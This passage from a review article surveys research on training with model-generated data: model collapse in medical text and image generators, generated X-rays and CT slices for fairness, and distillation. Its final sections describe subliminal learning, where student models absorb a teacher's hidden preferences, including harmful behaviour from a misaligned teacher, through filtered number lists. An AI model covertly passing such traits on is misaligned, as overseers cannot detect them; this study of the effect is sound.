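Salarian and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by generating extra records for every combination of age, race and sex with fewer than 150 real patients. They discarded records that looked unrealistic, added the rest to the real data and trained the generators again. The number of highly underrepresented subgroups fell from 25 to 12 for one generator, 24 to 13 for another and 21 to 16 for the third. Because this was bootstrapped augmentation, it could correct a group's share without adding information about its members. The researchers left open whether models trained on the new records would work better for those patients.

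Unequal errors can also grow when models supply the labels. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of disease cases in men and 20% in women, and a hospital trains the next classifier on its labels. If each new classifier repeats the previous one's misses and also misses the same proportion of the remaining cases, the third classifier will detect 73% of cases in men and 51% in women. The gap will have grown from 10 percentage points to 22. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that such cycles can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even if the first dataset is unbiased. Choosing training batches that represented each group reduced the harm.

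### How much real data helps

Total replacement of real data is a worst case for hospitals, which keep old records and still add notes written by people. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. They also tested chains in which part of each generation's training data was real. For text, they used GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports per generation. The table gives results for the fourth generation. The last column shows how many years, on average, the ages of patients in the generated X-rays would have to shift to match the real distribution.

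| Real share of training data | Perplexity on real reports | Error in age distribution (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.30 |
| 25% | 8.19 | 10.46 |
| 50% | 6.81 | 8.63 |
| 75% | 6.21 | 7.64 |

The first model's perplexity was about 5.4, so 25% real data prevented nearly all of the damage by that measure. It did not help preserve the age distribution. The share of men was closest to its original value with 50% real data, at 52.6%, but did not improve steadily as the proportion of real data increased.

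The model's reports lost most of their vocabulary even when its perplexity scores were good. With 25% real data, the reports it generated contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data at all. The original vocabulary was 3,611 words according to a caption and 6,025 according to the text. A model that sees some real reports in training can still predict others well while using the same few words when it writes.

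The researchers' filter used a larger GPT-2 model to compare reports, keeping the most unusual real reports and the synthetic reports most similar to real ones. With 25% real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, still less than 3% of the original. The density of medical terms was 64.7% of its starting value, compared with 48.8% without filtering, while perplexity barely changed. Because the filter selected both real and synthetic reports, the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from removing bad synthetic reports or from choosing more varied real ones.

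A different filter for images removed the quarter of synthetic X-rays with the lowest quality scores. When 25% of the data was real, the filter improved image quality by 40%, almost to the level of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data.

More synthetic data did not solve the problem. Perplexity reached 346.6 when the researchers increased the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 by the fourth generation, compared with 211.5 when they kept the number at 5,000. They conclude that the extra data made the decline worse. But the lower figure has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference may be due to chance.

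He and colleagues suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the training data may need to be real. They did not test accumulation.

### Fluent but wrong answers

Factual knowledge can also decline before fluency does. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3 on Wikipedia text. The model's own writing made up 25%, 50% or all of the training text. After each generation, they tested the model on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including history and world religions.

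With 25% or 50% synthetic text, the model continued to give well-formed answers as its accuracy fell. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, the chain with 25% synthetic text still answered correctly in the fourth generation, but by the sixth it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.94. With only synthetic text, the fourth generation gave irrelevant fragments with a probability of less than 0.08. A user would notice those fragments immediately but might believe the confident wrong answer.

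Two problems weaken this example. All three chains should have started from the same untouched model, yet the starting answer listed for the fully synthetic chain was already wrong. The experiment also had no chain trained only on real Wikipedia text, so training on unrelated articles may have caused some of the knowledge loss.

Another result from the study fits that explanation. When Keisha and colleagues used only passages related to religion, accuracy on the religion questions fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when they used general text.

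The type of prompt affected when the decline appeared. On American history questions, with 50% synthetic text, performance collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but held up until about the eighth when the prompt asked for a short answer. A test that uses only one type of prompt may therefore find the problem too late.

### Predicting which rare cases will vanish

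Counting how often a category appears can miss a loss within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20% of the real data. Each of six rounds used 72 new real images and 56 from the previous generator. In some of these six-round runs, they altered the generated images by adding random noise to the codes the generator made them from.

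After six rounds with noise, a classifier still recognised more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the share of typical bags, those that the classifier recognised at least as confidently as the median real bag, had fallen to 57% of its original level, compared with 82% without noise. The noise made typical bags less typical, but it also made some T-shirts look enough like bags to be counted as bags, so the total held up.

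Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to predict such losses without running every chain. They train many models for just one generation, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record what each model produces. From this they estimate P, a table of the probabilities that a training set with one number of rare examples leads to a set with another number in the next round. In the simplest version, the risk after six rounds is

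μP⁶h,

where μ gives the probabilities of the possible starting numbers. For each final number, h gives the probability that the resulting model has lost more than half of the typical cases.

For one setting with noise, the method predicted that 34.6% of chains would lose more than half of their typical bags, and 35.4% did. Its average error over four settings was 3.1 percentage points. The researchers also tried ten kinds of generator on simple two-dimensional data. The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points for nine of them and 16.4 points for the tenth. The tenth generator's output drifted further from the real data in every round, which tests of a single generation could not capture.

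The prediction also depends on measuring the right process. When the researchers used measurements made without noise to predict a chain with noise, they got a risk of 8.8% instead of 35.4%. All of these experiments used tiny training sets, and someone had to define the rare category in advance, so the method cannot predict the risk for a disease that nobody thought to track.

### Losing information before training starts

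Some information disappears before the final model is trained. When a dataset has thousands of variables, such as the activity of different genes, researchers often rank them by how strongly each is related to the outcome, then train a model on only the highest-ranked ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined this process when an earlier model has supplied the outcomes. The ranking then depends on what that model learned. If the earlier model no longer captures a relevant gene's relationship to the outcome, the gene may rank too low to be kept, and the final model cannot use it however well it is trained.

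Their simplest case has p unrelated variables, and each model in the chain learns from r examples, where r is less than p. With so few examples, a model can recover only part of the relationship between the variables and the outcome. On average, each variable's weight shrinks to r/p of its previous value, so after g generations it is

(r/p)ᵍ

times the original. With 4,000 variables and 2,000 examples, only 3% remains after five generations, and random noise increasingly determines the ranking. Without noise in the generated labels, the choice of variables eventually becomes no better than random. If researchers then keep 100 of the 4,000 variables, they lose an average of 97.5% of the useful signal.

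Zhang and Chen found a similar decline in a real dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 genes. As the labels passed through more generations, the selected genes differed more from those chosen with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels, so the choice of genes must have caused at least part of the decline.

Keeping real labels for half of the samples helped. Accumulating data generally helped more, although the selected genes were less stable under one of the three ranking methods. Neither is certain to work. If genes are correlated, an irrelevant one can rank above a relevant one, and collecting more data with the same bias only reinforces the wrong ranking. The proof that error stays bounded under accumulation therefore does not cover a model whose variables were chosen by ranking them like this.

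## Whether generated images can fill gaps in medical data

He and colleagues got mixed results from adding generated X-rays to real ones, but they could not direct their generator to produce the kinds of cases they lacked. Other groups have built generators that allow this control, and they use them to add images of patients who are scarce in the real data. However, a generator trained on that data also has few examples of those patients to learn from.

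### Balancing a dataset with a generator

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues at Google tested this approach on three kinds of medical image, following the same steps for each.

1. They train a diffusion model on labelled images, plus unlabelled ones if they have any. The model learns to generate an image for a given diagnosis and, in some experiments, for a given attribute such as the patient's sex or the hospital.
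2. They generate images with every value of the attribute equally often, but keep each disease as common as it is in the real data. A dataset of 900 women and 100 men would lead to equal numbers of generated women and men.
3. They train a classifier on real and generated images together, in whatever proportion works best on a separate validation set.

They then test the classifier on real images, both from familiar sites and from sites that supplied no labelled training data.

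The first task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches of microscope images. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a classifier trained at one may fail at another. At an unseen hospital, a classifier trained with both generated images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate than one trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone. This implies that colour changes alone raised accuracy by about 44%.

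Generated images helped more when labels were scarce. In tests at the training hospitals, 1 to 10 labelled patches from two of the three hospitals were enough, with generated images, to match the basic classifier's performance with 1,000.

Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 chest X-rays from Stanford and tested on 17,723 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the NIH images, the average AUC for five findings rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the difference in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%, from about 0.07 to 0.04. AUC for an enlarged heart rose by 21.1%, but AUC for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) barely rose at the new site.

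Balanced sampling cannot explain the smaller sex gap, because the X-ray generator took only a diagnosis as input and could not produce images of men or women on request. The best X-ray classifier was trained only on generated images.

The third task was to recognise 27 skin conditions from labelled cases in Hawaii and California. In the hardest version, the researchers kept at most 100 labelled images of one sex. Generated images then raised the classifier's detection rate for high-risk skin cancers by a relative 27.3% on similar patients and 63.5% on patients in Australia. The sex that was scarce in training was common in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group had a large effect on the result there.

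Oversampling, which repeats the real images of a scarce group, is a much simpler remedy. Ktena and colleagues tried it only on skin images, where it slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes but helped much less than the generator. It is unknown whether oversampling would have matched the generator on X-rays or tissue images.

### Where the outside information entered

Kulynych and colleagues count this work as external augmentation, but that description fits the three experiments to different degrees.

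| Task | What the generator saw that the classifier did not | Images from the unseen test sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue | 1.8 million unlabelled patches from the training hospitals | No |
| Chest X-rays | Stanford X-rays with uncertain labels | No |
| Skin conditions | Unlabelled images from the United States, Australia and Colombia | Yes |

Only the skin generator had learned what images from the new sites look like, which may partly explain the large gain in Australia. None of the competing methods used the unlabelled images, so the experiment cannot show that a generator is the best way to use them.

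The X-ray generator was not trained on data from the NIH's patients, yet its images helped classifiers more on the NIH's X-rays than on Stanford's. Ktena and colleagues regard the generator as a form of regularisation, which discourages a classifier from relying on accidental features of its training set. They suspect it does this by producing unusually typical examples. Doctors had confidently identified melanoma in only five of more than 15,000 real skin images, but the skin-image generator could produce many clear examples.

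Typical examples are less helpful to people whose disease looks unusual. Choosing typical pictures also makes later generators trained on them produce less varied images, as Alemohammad and colleagues found with faces.

Three dermatologists each examined 488 of the generated skin images and considered about half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the requested condition 56% of the time. On a separate set of real images, dermatologists' first diagnoses matched their colleagues' combined opinion 54% of the time. The generated images therefore showed recognisable diseases, but the eight conditions tested included the four most common, which are easiest for a generator to learn.

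### Four ways to train on generated X-rays

The X-ray generator RoentGen-v2 gave researchers more control over the sex, race and age of the patients in its images. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes how a Stanford-led team built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on about 68,000 X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. For each report, the team then requested an X-ray for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Classifiers checked whether the images matched the requested sex, race and age.

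About 9% of the requests failed this check repeatedly, almost always on race. The final set of 565,154 images included about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 98,000 for Asian patients, who also had the fewest real images.

The researchers compared four training strategies: real images only, generated images only, a mixture of the two, and pretraining on generated images followed by fine-tuning on real ones. The table gives the average AUC for eight labels. All the real training images came from Boston.

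| Test site | Real only | Generated only | Mixture | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing generated and real images raised AUC by an average of 2.7% in relative terms, while training in two stages raised it by 6.5%. A classifier pretrained on generated images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000.

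The results for fairness were less consistent. The researchers grouped patients by sex and race, or by sex and age, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among the groups. Two-stage training narrowed this gap by an average of 16% at the hospitals outside Boston where they could measure it. In Boston, the gap by sex and race stayed at 0.149, and Asian women were the only group there that did not clearly benefit. In Alicante, the gap by sex and age widened from 0.295 to 0.315.

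Results were better on a second measure, the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a classifier reports no finding for a patient who has one. The difference in this rate between the best and worst groups fell by 19.3% on average, and it fell at all four hospitals where the researchers compared groups.

Every strategy that used generated images drew on the same balanced set, so the comparison cannot show how much the balancing contributed. Each disease was also as common in that set as in the Boston data. The comparison therefore tests whether a generator can help underrepresented patients, but not whether it can supply images of a rare disease.

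RoentGen-v2 drew on outside information from the web images behind Stable Diffusion, the full text of the radiology reports, and the classifiers that checked its output. The disease classifier that trained only on real X-rays received labels that a program had extracted from each X-ray's report. The generated images may therefore have passed on details from the reports that those labels left out.

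### A comparison between different models

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training on generated X-rays consistently reduces gaps by sex, race and age. They adapted Stable Diffusion to Stanford X-rays and generated about 84,000 images, with equal numbers for each label. Only about a tenth of the images came with demographic information, so the set could do little to balance demographic groups directly.

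The main evidence is a table comparing two classifiers trained with generated images to five others. The AUC gap by race is 0.014 and 0.013 for the first two, and between 0.018 and 0.071 for the rest. But the others are different models, so the table doesn't show whether the data or the model design explains the difference. One of the five also matched the better of the two on the gap by sex, at 0.011, and another had a slightly smaller gap by age, 0.016 against 0.017.

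Rehman and colleagues summarise a like-for-like test of the same classifier trained with and without generated images. When the share of generated images rose from zero to 100%, the race gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010 and AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the same classifier reaches an AUC of at most 0.818 when trained only on real images.

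The evidence on accuracy is better because Rehman and colleagues compare each model with and without generated images. Adding them raised one classifier's AUC from 0.792 to 0.858 on NIH X-rays and from 0.813 to 0.821 on Boston ones. But both hospitals had also supplied real training images, so these results don't show how well the classifier would work at a new site. The claim about smaller gaps needs a clearer comparison before anyone relies on it.

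### The worst-served group in chest CT

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* reports some of the largest gains for small groups. The task was to distinguish lungs with COVID-19 from normal lungs in CT slices, which are single cross-sections of the chest. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to generate slices for a given sex, age band and diagnosis, then produced 2,000 for each of the 20 combinations.

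They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of diseased and healthy slices the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of healthy slices it labels as diseased, and FN is the number of diseased slices it labels as healthy. An MCC of 1 means every label is correct, 0 is no better than guessing, and −1 means every label is wrong.

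MCC is useful when one class is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 slices show disease, and a classifier finds 5 of them but also flags 5 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is only 0.44.

The table gives the average MCC over ten groups, defined by sex and age, and the MCC for the group with the worst result.

| Training data for the classifier | Average MCC | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
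| Class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 generated, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All real and 40,000 generated, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 generated, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the classifier was fine-tuned on just 1% of the real training slices, yet its result for the worst group was three times as high as when it was fine-tuned on all of them.

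The study concludes that adding generated images to only 500 real slices does harm. A classifier trained on the mixture scored below one trained on all the real data, but the study includes no classifier trained on the 500 real slices alone, which is the alternative for someone with so little data.

The comparison between mixing and two-stage training is sounder because both used the same generated slices and almost the same number of real ones. In the mixture, generated slices outnumber real ones by 80 to 1, so the real slices can do little to correct the generator's errors. In two-stage training, the classifier first learns general features from the generated slices and is then fine-tuned on only real ones.

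Balancing the generated slices also mattered. A classifier pretrained on slices that copied the real mix of patients and diagnoses did worse than one trained on all the real data, no matter how many real slices it was fine-tuned on.

The claim about 1% of the data does not count the generator's training data, which was 62,829 real slices from 644 other patients. That is more than the classifier's entire real training set, and a hospital with only 585 slices could not have built the generator. The benefit is another case of external augmentation, and the study did not test training a classifier directly on those 62,829 slices.

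These experiments also appear to have tested the classifier on the same slices. If so, the generated images may have carried information about the test patients into the classifier's training, which would exaggerate the gains.

It is also unclear how well the generator depicted the groups. A separate classifier recognised the requested sex in about 85% of the generated slices, but the requested age band in only 33% to 37%. Random guessing among the five bands would give 20%. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's errors, but many slices labelled as patients over 80 probably did not look like patients over 80.

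By contrast, the generated slices almost always showed the intended diagnosis. Half of the slices in every group showed COVID-19, so a classifier could not use signs of age or sex as a clue to the disease. This balance may explain more of the gain than any accurate picture of how COVID-19 looks in the oldest or youngest patients.

### Changing one attribute of a real patient

A generator can also edit a real patient's image, such as a chest X-ray. The result, called a counterfactual image, shows the same patient with one attribute changed, for example without fluid around the lungs. The model first encodes the original image as a set of numbers. Researchers then change the chosen attribute, decide which related attributes should change with it, and have the model generate the new image.

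Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three ways to handle the related attributes. In their data, patients with pleural effusion were older on average than those without it, at 63.1 years against 58.7. The fluid also compresses the lungs. If a researcher removes the effusion from an older patient's X-ray, the methods lead to different images:

- The deterministic method changes nothing else, so the lungs stay compressed.
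- The undirected method follows statistical associations, so the lungs expand but the patient also tends to become younger.
- The causal method follows an assumed diagram of causes and effects. The lungs expand, but the patient's age stays the same because effusion does not cause age.

To test whether such images reduce bias, the researchers created a false link between sex and disease. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men in the training set were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. A classifier could then do well in training by recognising a patient's sex. The researchers generated one image for each real one, with the link reversed, and tested the classifier on real X-rays without the false link. They also varied the share of training images that had labels, from 100% to 1%.

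Without generated images, the average AUC over all these conditions was 0.789. Both edited images and entirely new ones raised it.

| How related attributes change | New images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.807 | 0.798 |
| Undirected | 0.822 | 0.815 |
| Causal | 0.823 | 0.817 |

Modelling the related attributes helped, but knowing which one caused the other added almost nothing to average accuracy. Edited images looked more realistic and tended to work better when most images had labels. With few labels, new images did better because edited images stay close to existing ones, which makes the set less varied.

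Generated images could not remove the false link between sex and effusion when the link had no exceptions. When every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had an effusion, the AUC was 0.503 without generated images and at most 0.527 with them. The generator had no examples of men with effusions, so it could not separate features of the disease from features of the patient's sex. When 5% of each sex were exceptions, generated images raised the AUC from 0.818 to as much as 0.843.

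The choice of method mattered more for fairness between age groups. On X-rays from the Boston hospital, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without generated images, 0.070 with images from the undirected method, and 0.052 with images from the causal method. The undirected method tended to make healthy patients young and sick ones old, which strengthened a link between age and disease that was already in the data.

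The causal method depends on someone supplying the right diagram. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the diagram's arrows in an experiment with coloured digits, the causal method did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods.

Edited images can also show what a classifier relies on. If changing something irrelevant to the disease changes the diagnosis, the classifier has learned a shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts pretrained generators to make such edits and uses them to detect and reduce shortcuts. *CIPHER* (2026) also uses a causal diagram to control the images it generates, and reports a higher average AUC and smaller gaps between groups when the test data differs from the training data.

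### When generated images help

A generator can produce useful images of a demographic group missing from its training data if it has learned the group's attributes from other groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* describes a chest X-ray generator that encodes age, sex and race separately, so it can combine what it learned from images of older patients, women and Asian patients to generate X-rays of older Asian women. This is useful because the rarest combinations in its data had only 47 to 92 images each. The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and compared the generated images with real ones from the missing groups.

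CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than RoentGen-v2's in all 16 groups, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. Its average advantage over a third generator, FairDiffusion, was small enough to be due to chance. The method also assumes that the effects of age, sex and race combine predictably. If a disease looked different only in older Asian women, separate knowledge of each trait would not reveal it.

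Generated images also have to resemble what a real scanner produces. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) generated X-rays with Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator. The raw images had watermarks and showed too much of the body. A pneumonia classifier trained on them had an AUC of 0.643 on one set of real X-rays. Cropping the same images raised the AUC to 0.792, compared with 0.845 for a classifier trained on an equal number of real X-rays.

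The same team used Nano Banana to add images of underrepresented age groups to a set of neck-artery ultrasounds used to predict patients' age groups. AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.777 for patients aged 44 or younger and from 0.790 to 0.814 for those aged 60 or older. When the researchers instead replaced 240 real images from these groups with generated ones, the average AUC hardly changed, at 0.729 compared with 0.719 for the real images. The gain therefore seems to have come mainly from having more images, since the generated ones could replace some of the real ones but were not clearly better.

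Generated images are likely to help more where labels are scarce and the generator can learn from other images than where simpler methods already work, as colour changes did for tissue samples. When only a few hundred real images are available, the CT results suggest training the classifier on generated images first and real ones last.

A classifier with a higher AUC is not necessarily ready for use with patients, because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks them, and doctors may also need its scores to be accurate probabilities. If a classifier gives 100 patients a 20% risk of disease, about 20 of them should have it. Peng and colleagues found that, in two tasks, classifiers trained only on generated images gave more accurate probabilities than those trained on real images, but generally overestimated the risk in others.

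Results can also change sharply from one group of patients to another. A classifier trained on Nano Banana's images of the retina detected retinal detachment with an AUC of 0.963 on a public dataset but only 0.663 on a private one. The AUC of a specialist model trained on real images fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the private cases were probably harder for any model. A hospital that tested either model only on the public dataset would greatly overestimate the model's performance on the private one.

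## What a model inherits from the model that taught it

Model collapse takes several generations, but a student model can pick up its teacher's faults in a single round of training. Many developers now build their smaller models by distillation, so it matters whether those models learn only the intended skill. Researchers agree that a student copies at least some of the wrong answers it trains on, but they disagree about how well more data corrects those errors and whether a student also acquires tendencies that are never mentioned in its training examples.

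### Errors that more data does not remove

Averaging over similar examples removes a teacher's random errors, as it did with mislabelled photographs, but leaves its systematic ones, such as underestimating the risk of pneumonia for everyone over 80. If a teacher's risk estimates have random errors of typically 10 percentage points and a systematic error of 5, a student that averages them over a hundred similar X-rays is still typically off by 5.1 points. More images cannot bring its error below 5 points. Dohmatob and colleagues found a similar limit with consistently wrong labels.

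*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proposes a way to get below this floor. Suppose Hospital A has labelled X-rays and Hospital B has only unlabelled ones. In ordinary distillation, a teacher trained at Hospital A labels Hospital B's X-rays, and the student learns to match those labels. In the new method, the teacher estimates the student's mistakes instead.

1. The student makes predictions for Hospital A's X-rays, and the researchers compare them with the true labels.
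2. The teacher learns to predict the student's errors from the images.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on Hospital B's X-rays, and the student adjusts its predictions there to correct them.
4. The process repeats until the student stops changing.

Suppose the teacher always estimates 80% of the true value. If the true value is 10, a student that matches the teacher learns 8 and stays there. In the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error, and the student adds that estimate to its prediction. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 8, so the student moves to 8. Its remaining error is 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92 in the next round. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now applies only to the student's remaining error. Real labels also contain noise, which the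 student would eventually learn too, so its training must include a penalty on overly complicated predictions.

Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that the difference can be large. In a family of regression problems that they constructed, a student that matches a biased teacher always has an error above a fixed level, however much data it has and however well its own settings are tuned. With their method, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to

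n^(−2β/(2α+1)),

where n is the number of labelled examples, and α and β describe how quickly fine detail becomes less important in the data from the first and second hospitals. If both equal 1, a thousand times as much data reduces the error about a hundredfold. No method using the same data can improve on that rate.

They also tested the method on photographs in ten classes, using teachers that were deliberately too small. The teachers learned from clean images, and the students had to classify pixelated or distorted ones. Ordinary matching did slightly better when the distortion was mild, but the new method did better as the distortion became more severe, especially with the more limited teacher. The method requires real labels and a teacher that developers can retrain in every round, so a developer who has only a commercial model's answers cannot use it.

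### Good habits that fail to transfer

A student may also fail to learn a useful ability from its teacher. Image classifiers often rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. Training methods known as debiasing discourage this. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested whether distillation passes this benefit on to the student. The study used eight debiasing methods as well as ordinary training, on text and image models of several sizes. It measured the gap between each model's score on ordinary test cases and its score on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

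Students generally had larger gaps than their teachers. Using a bigger teacher did not reliably narrow the gap, and in one comparison without debiasing, it widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Abilities transferred better between models of similar size.

A small student might do worse than a large teacher however it was trained, so a fairer comparison is with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Distilled students did better than those models on ordinary cases and about the same on hard ones. The gap between their ordinary and hard scores was therefore wider mainly because their ordinary scores had improved. This comparison gives weaker evidence of harm than the comparison with teachers, but it shows that distillation added little protection against shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues propose adding better training data, distilling repeatedly, or starting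 the student from the teacher's weights.

### Style without accuracy

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues examined those claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

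Results were different on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on varied conversations made the models less accurate while making them sound more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, which rose to 81% after training on 150 million tokens. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked to compare two methods of reinforcement learning, one of the trained models wrote an overview, a tidy list and a summary, almost all of it false.

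Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of further training mainly changes how it uses that knowledge. They also warned that a student model trained to give answers it has no basis for may learn to guess. Training on a narrower set of questions worked better, but those questions were modelled on examples from Natural Questions, so some of the gain may have come from learning the expected format. The students also copied some useful behavior from ChatGPT, such as declining requests, which made their output less toxic.

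Later distillation improved reasoning much more, for example when DeepSeek trained stronger base models on R1's checked solutions. The 2023 result therefore no longer supports a general claim that students learn only style, but it is still a good reason not to judge a student by how convincing its answers sound, particularly on subjects where nobody has checked the teacher's answers.

### A preference hidden in numbers

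A student model can learn other things from a teacher's answers even after they have been checked for mistakes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's preference from data unrelated to that preference. Nature published a revised version of their paper in April 2026.

1. Researchers give a language model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
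2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers. A program discards any continuation that contains anything else.
3. The researchers take a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, and fine-tune it on the numbers.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal. They put the same question to a control student, trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

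According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Preferences also passed through computer code. Numbers from a teacher trained to behave badly led students to produce harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

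Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts with its teacher's parameters and learns from the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number lists changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

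Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. If Δ was itself a training step towards naming owls, the student's step on number lists also makes owls more likely, or at least no less likely. A student that starts from different parameters responds differently to the same numbers, so this guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem gives a direction for the student's movement but not a distance. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters. A teacher that was only given an instruction in its prompt has the same parameters as the student, so the theorem does not directly cover experiments with such teachers.

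van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest changes involved politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students became less likely to name some animals, including elephants, after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

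A simple classifier trained to distinguish numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. Other work suggests that a few tokens matter most. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probabilities a model assigned to the same text under biased and neutral prompts. In sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, five tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference.

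### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap alternative to changing all of a model's weights. It leaves a table of weights W₀ as it is and adds a correction built from two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α controls the size of the correction. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000.

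With Qwen2.5-7B, preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks. The original model named wolves 9% of the time, while the student named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The best rank varied by animal, and the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights.

The system prompt mattered just as much. In these experiments, it identified the student as Qwen or as ChatGPT, or was left empty. The table shows how often, at rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves.

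| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
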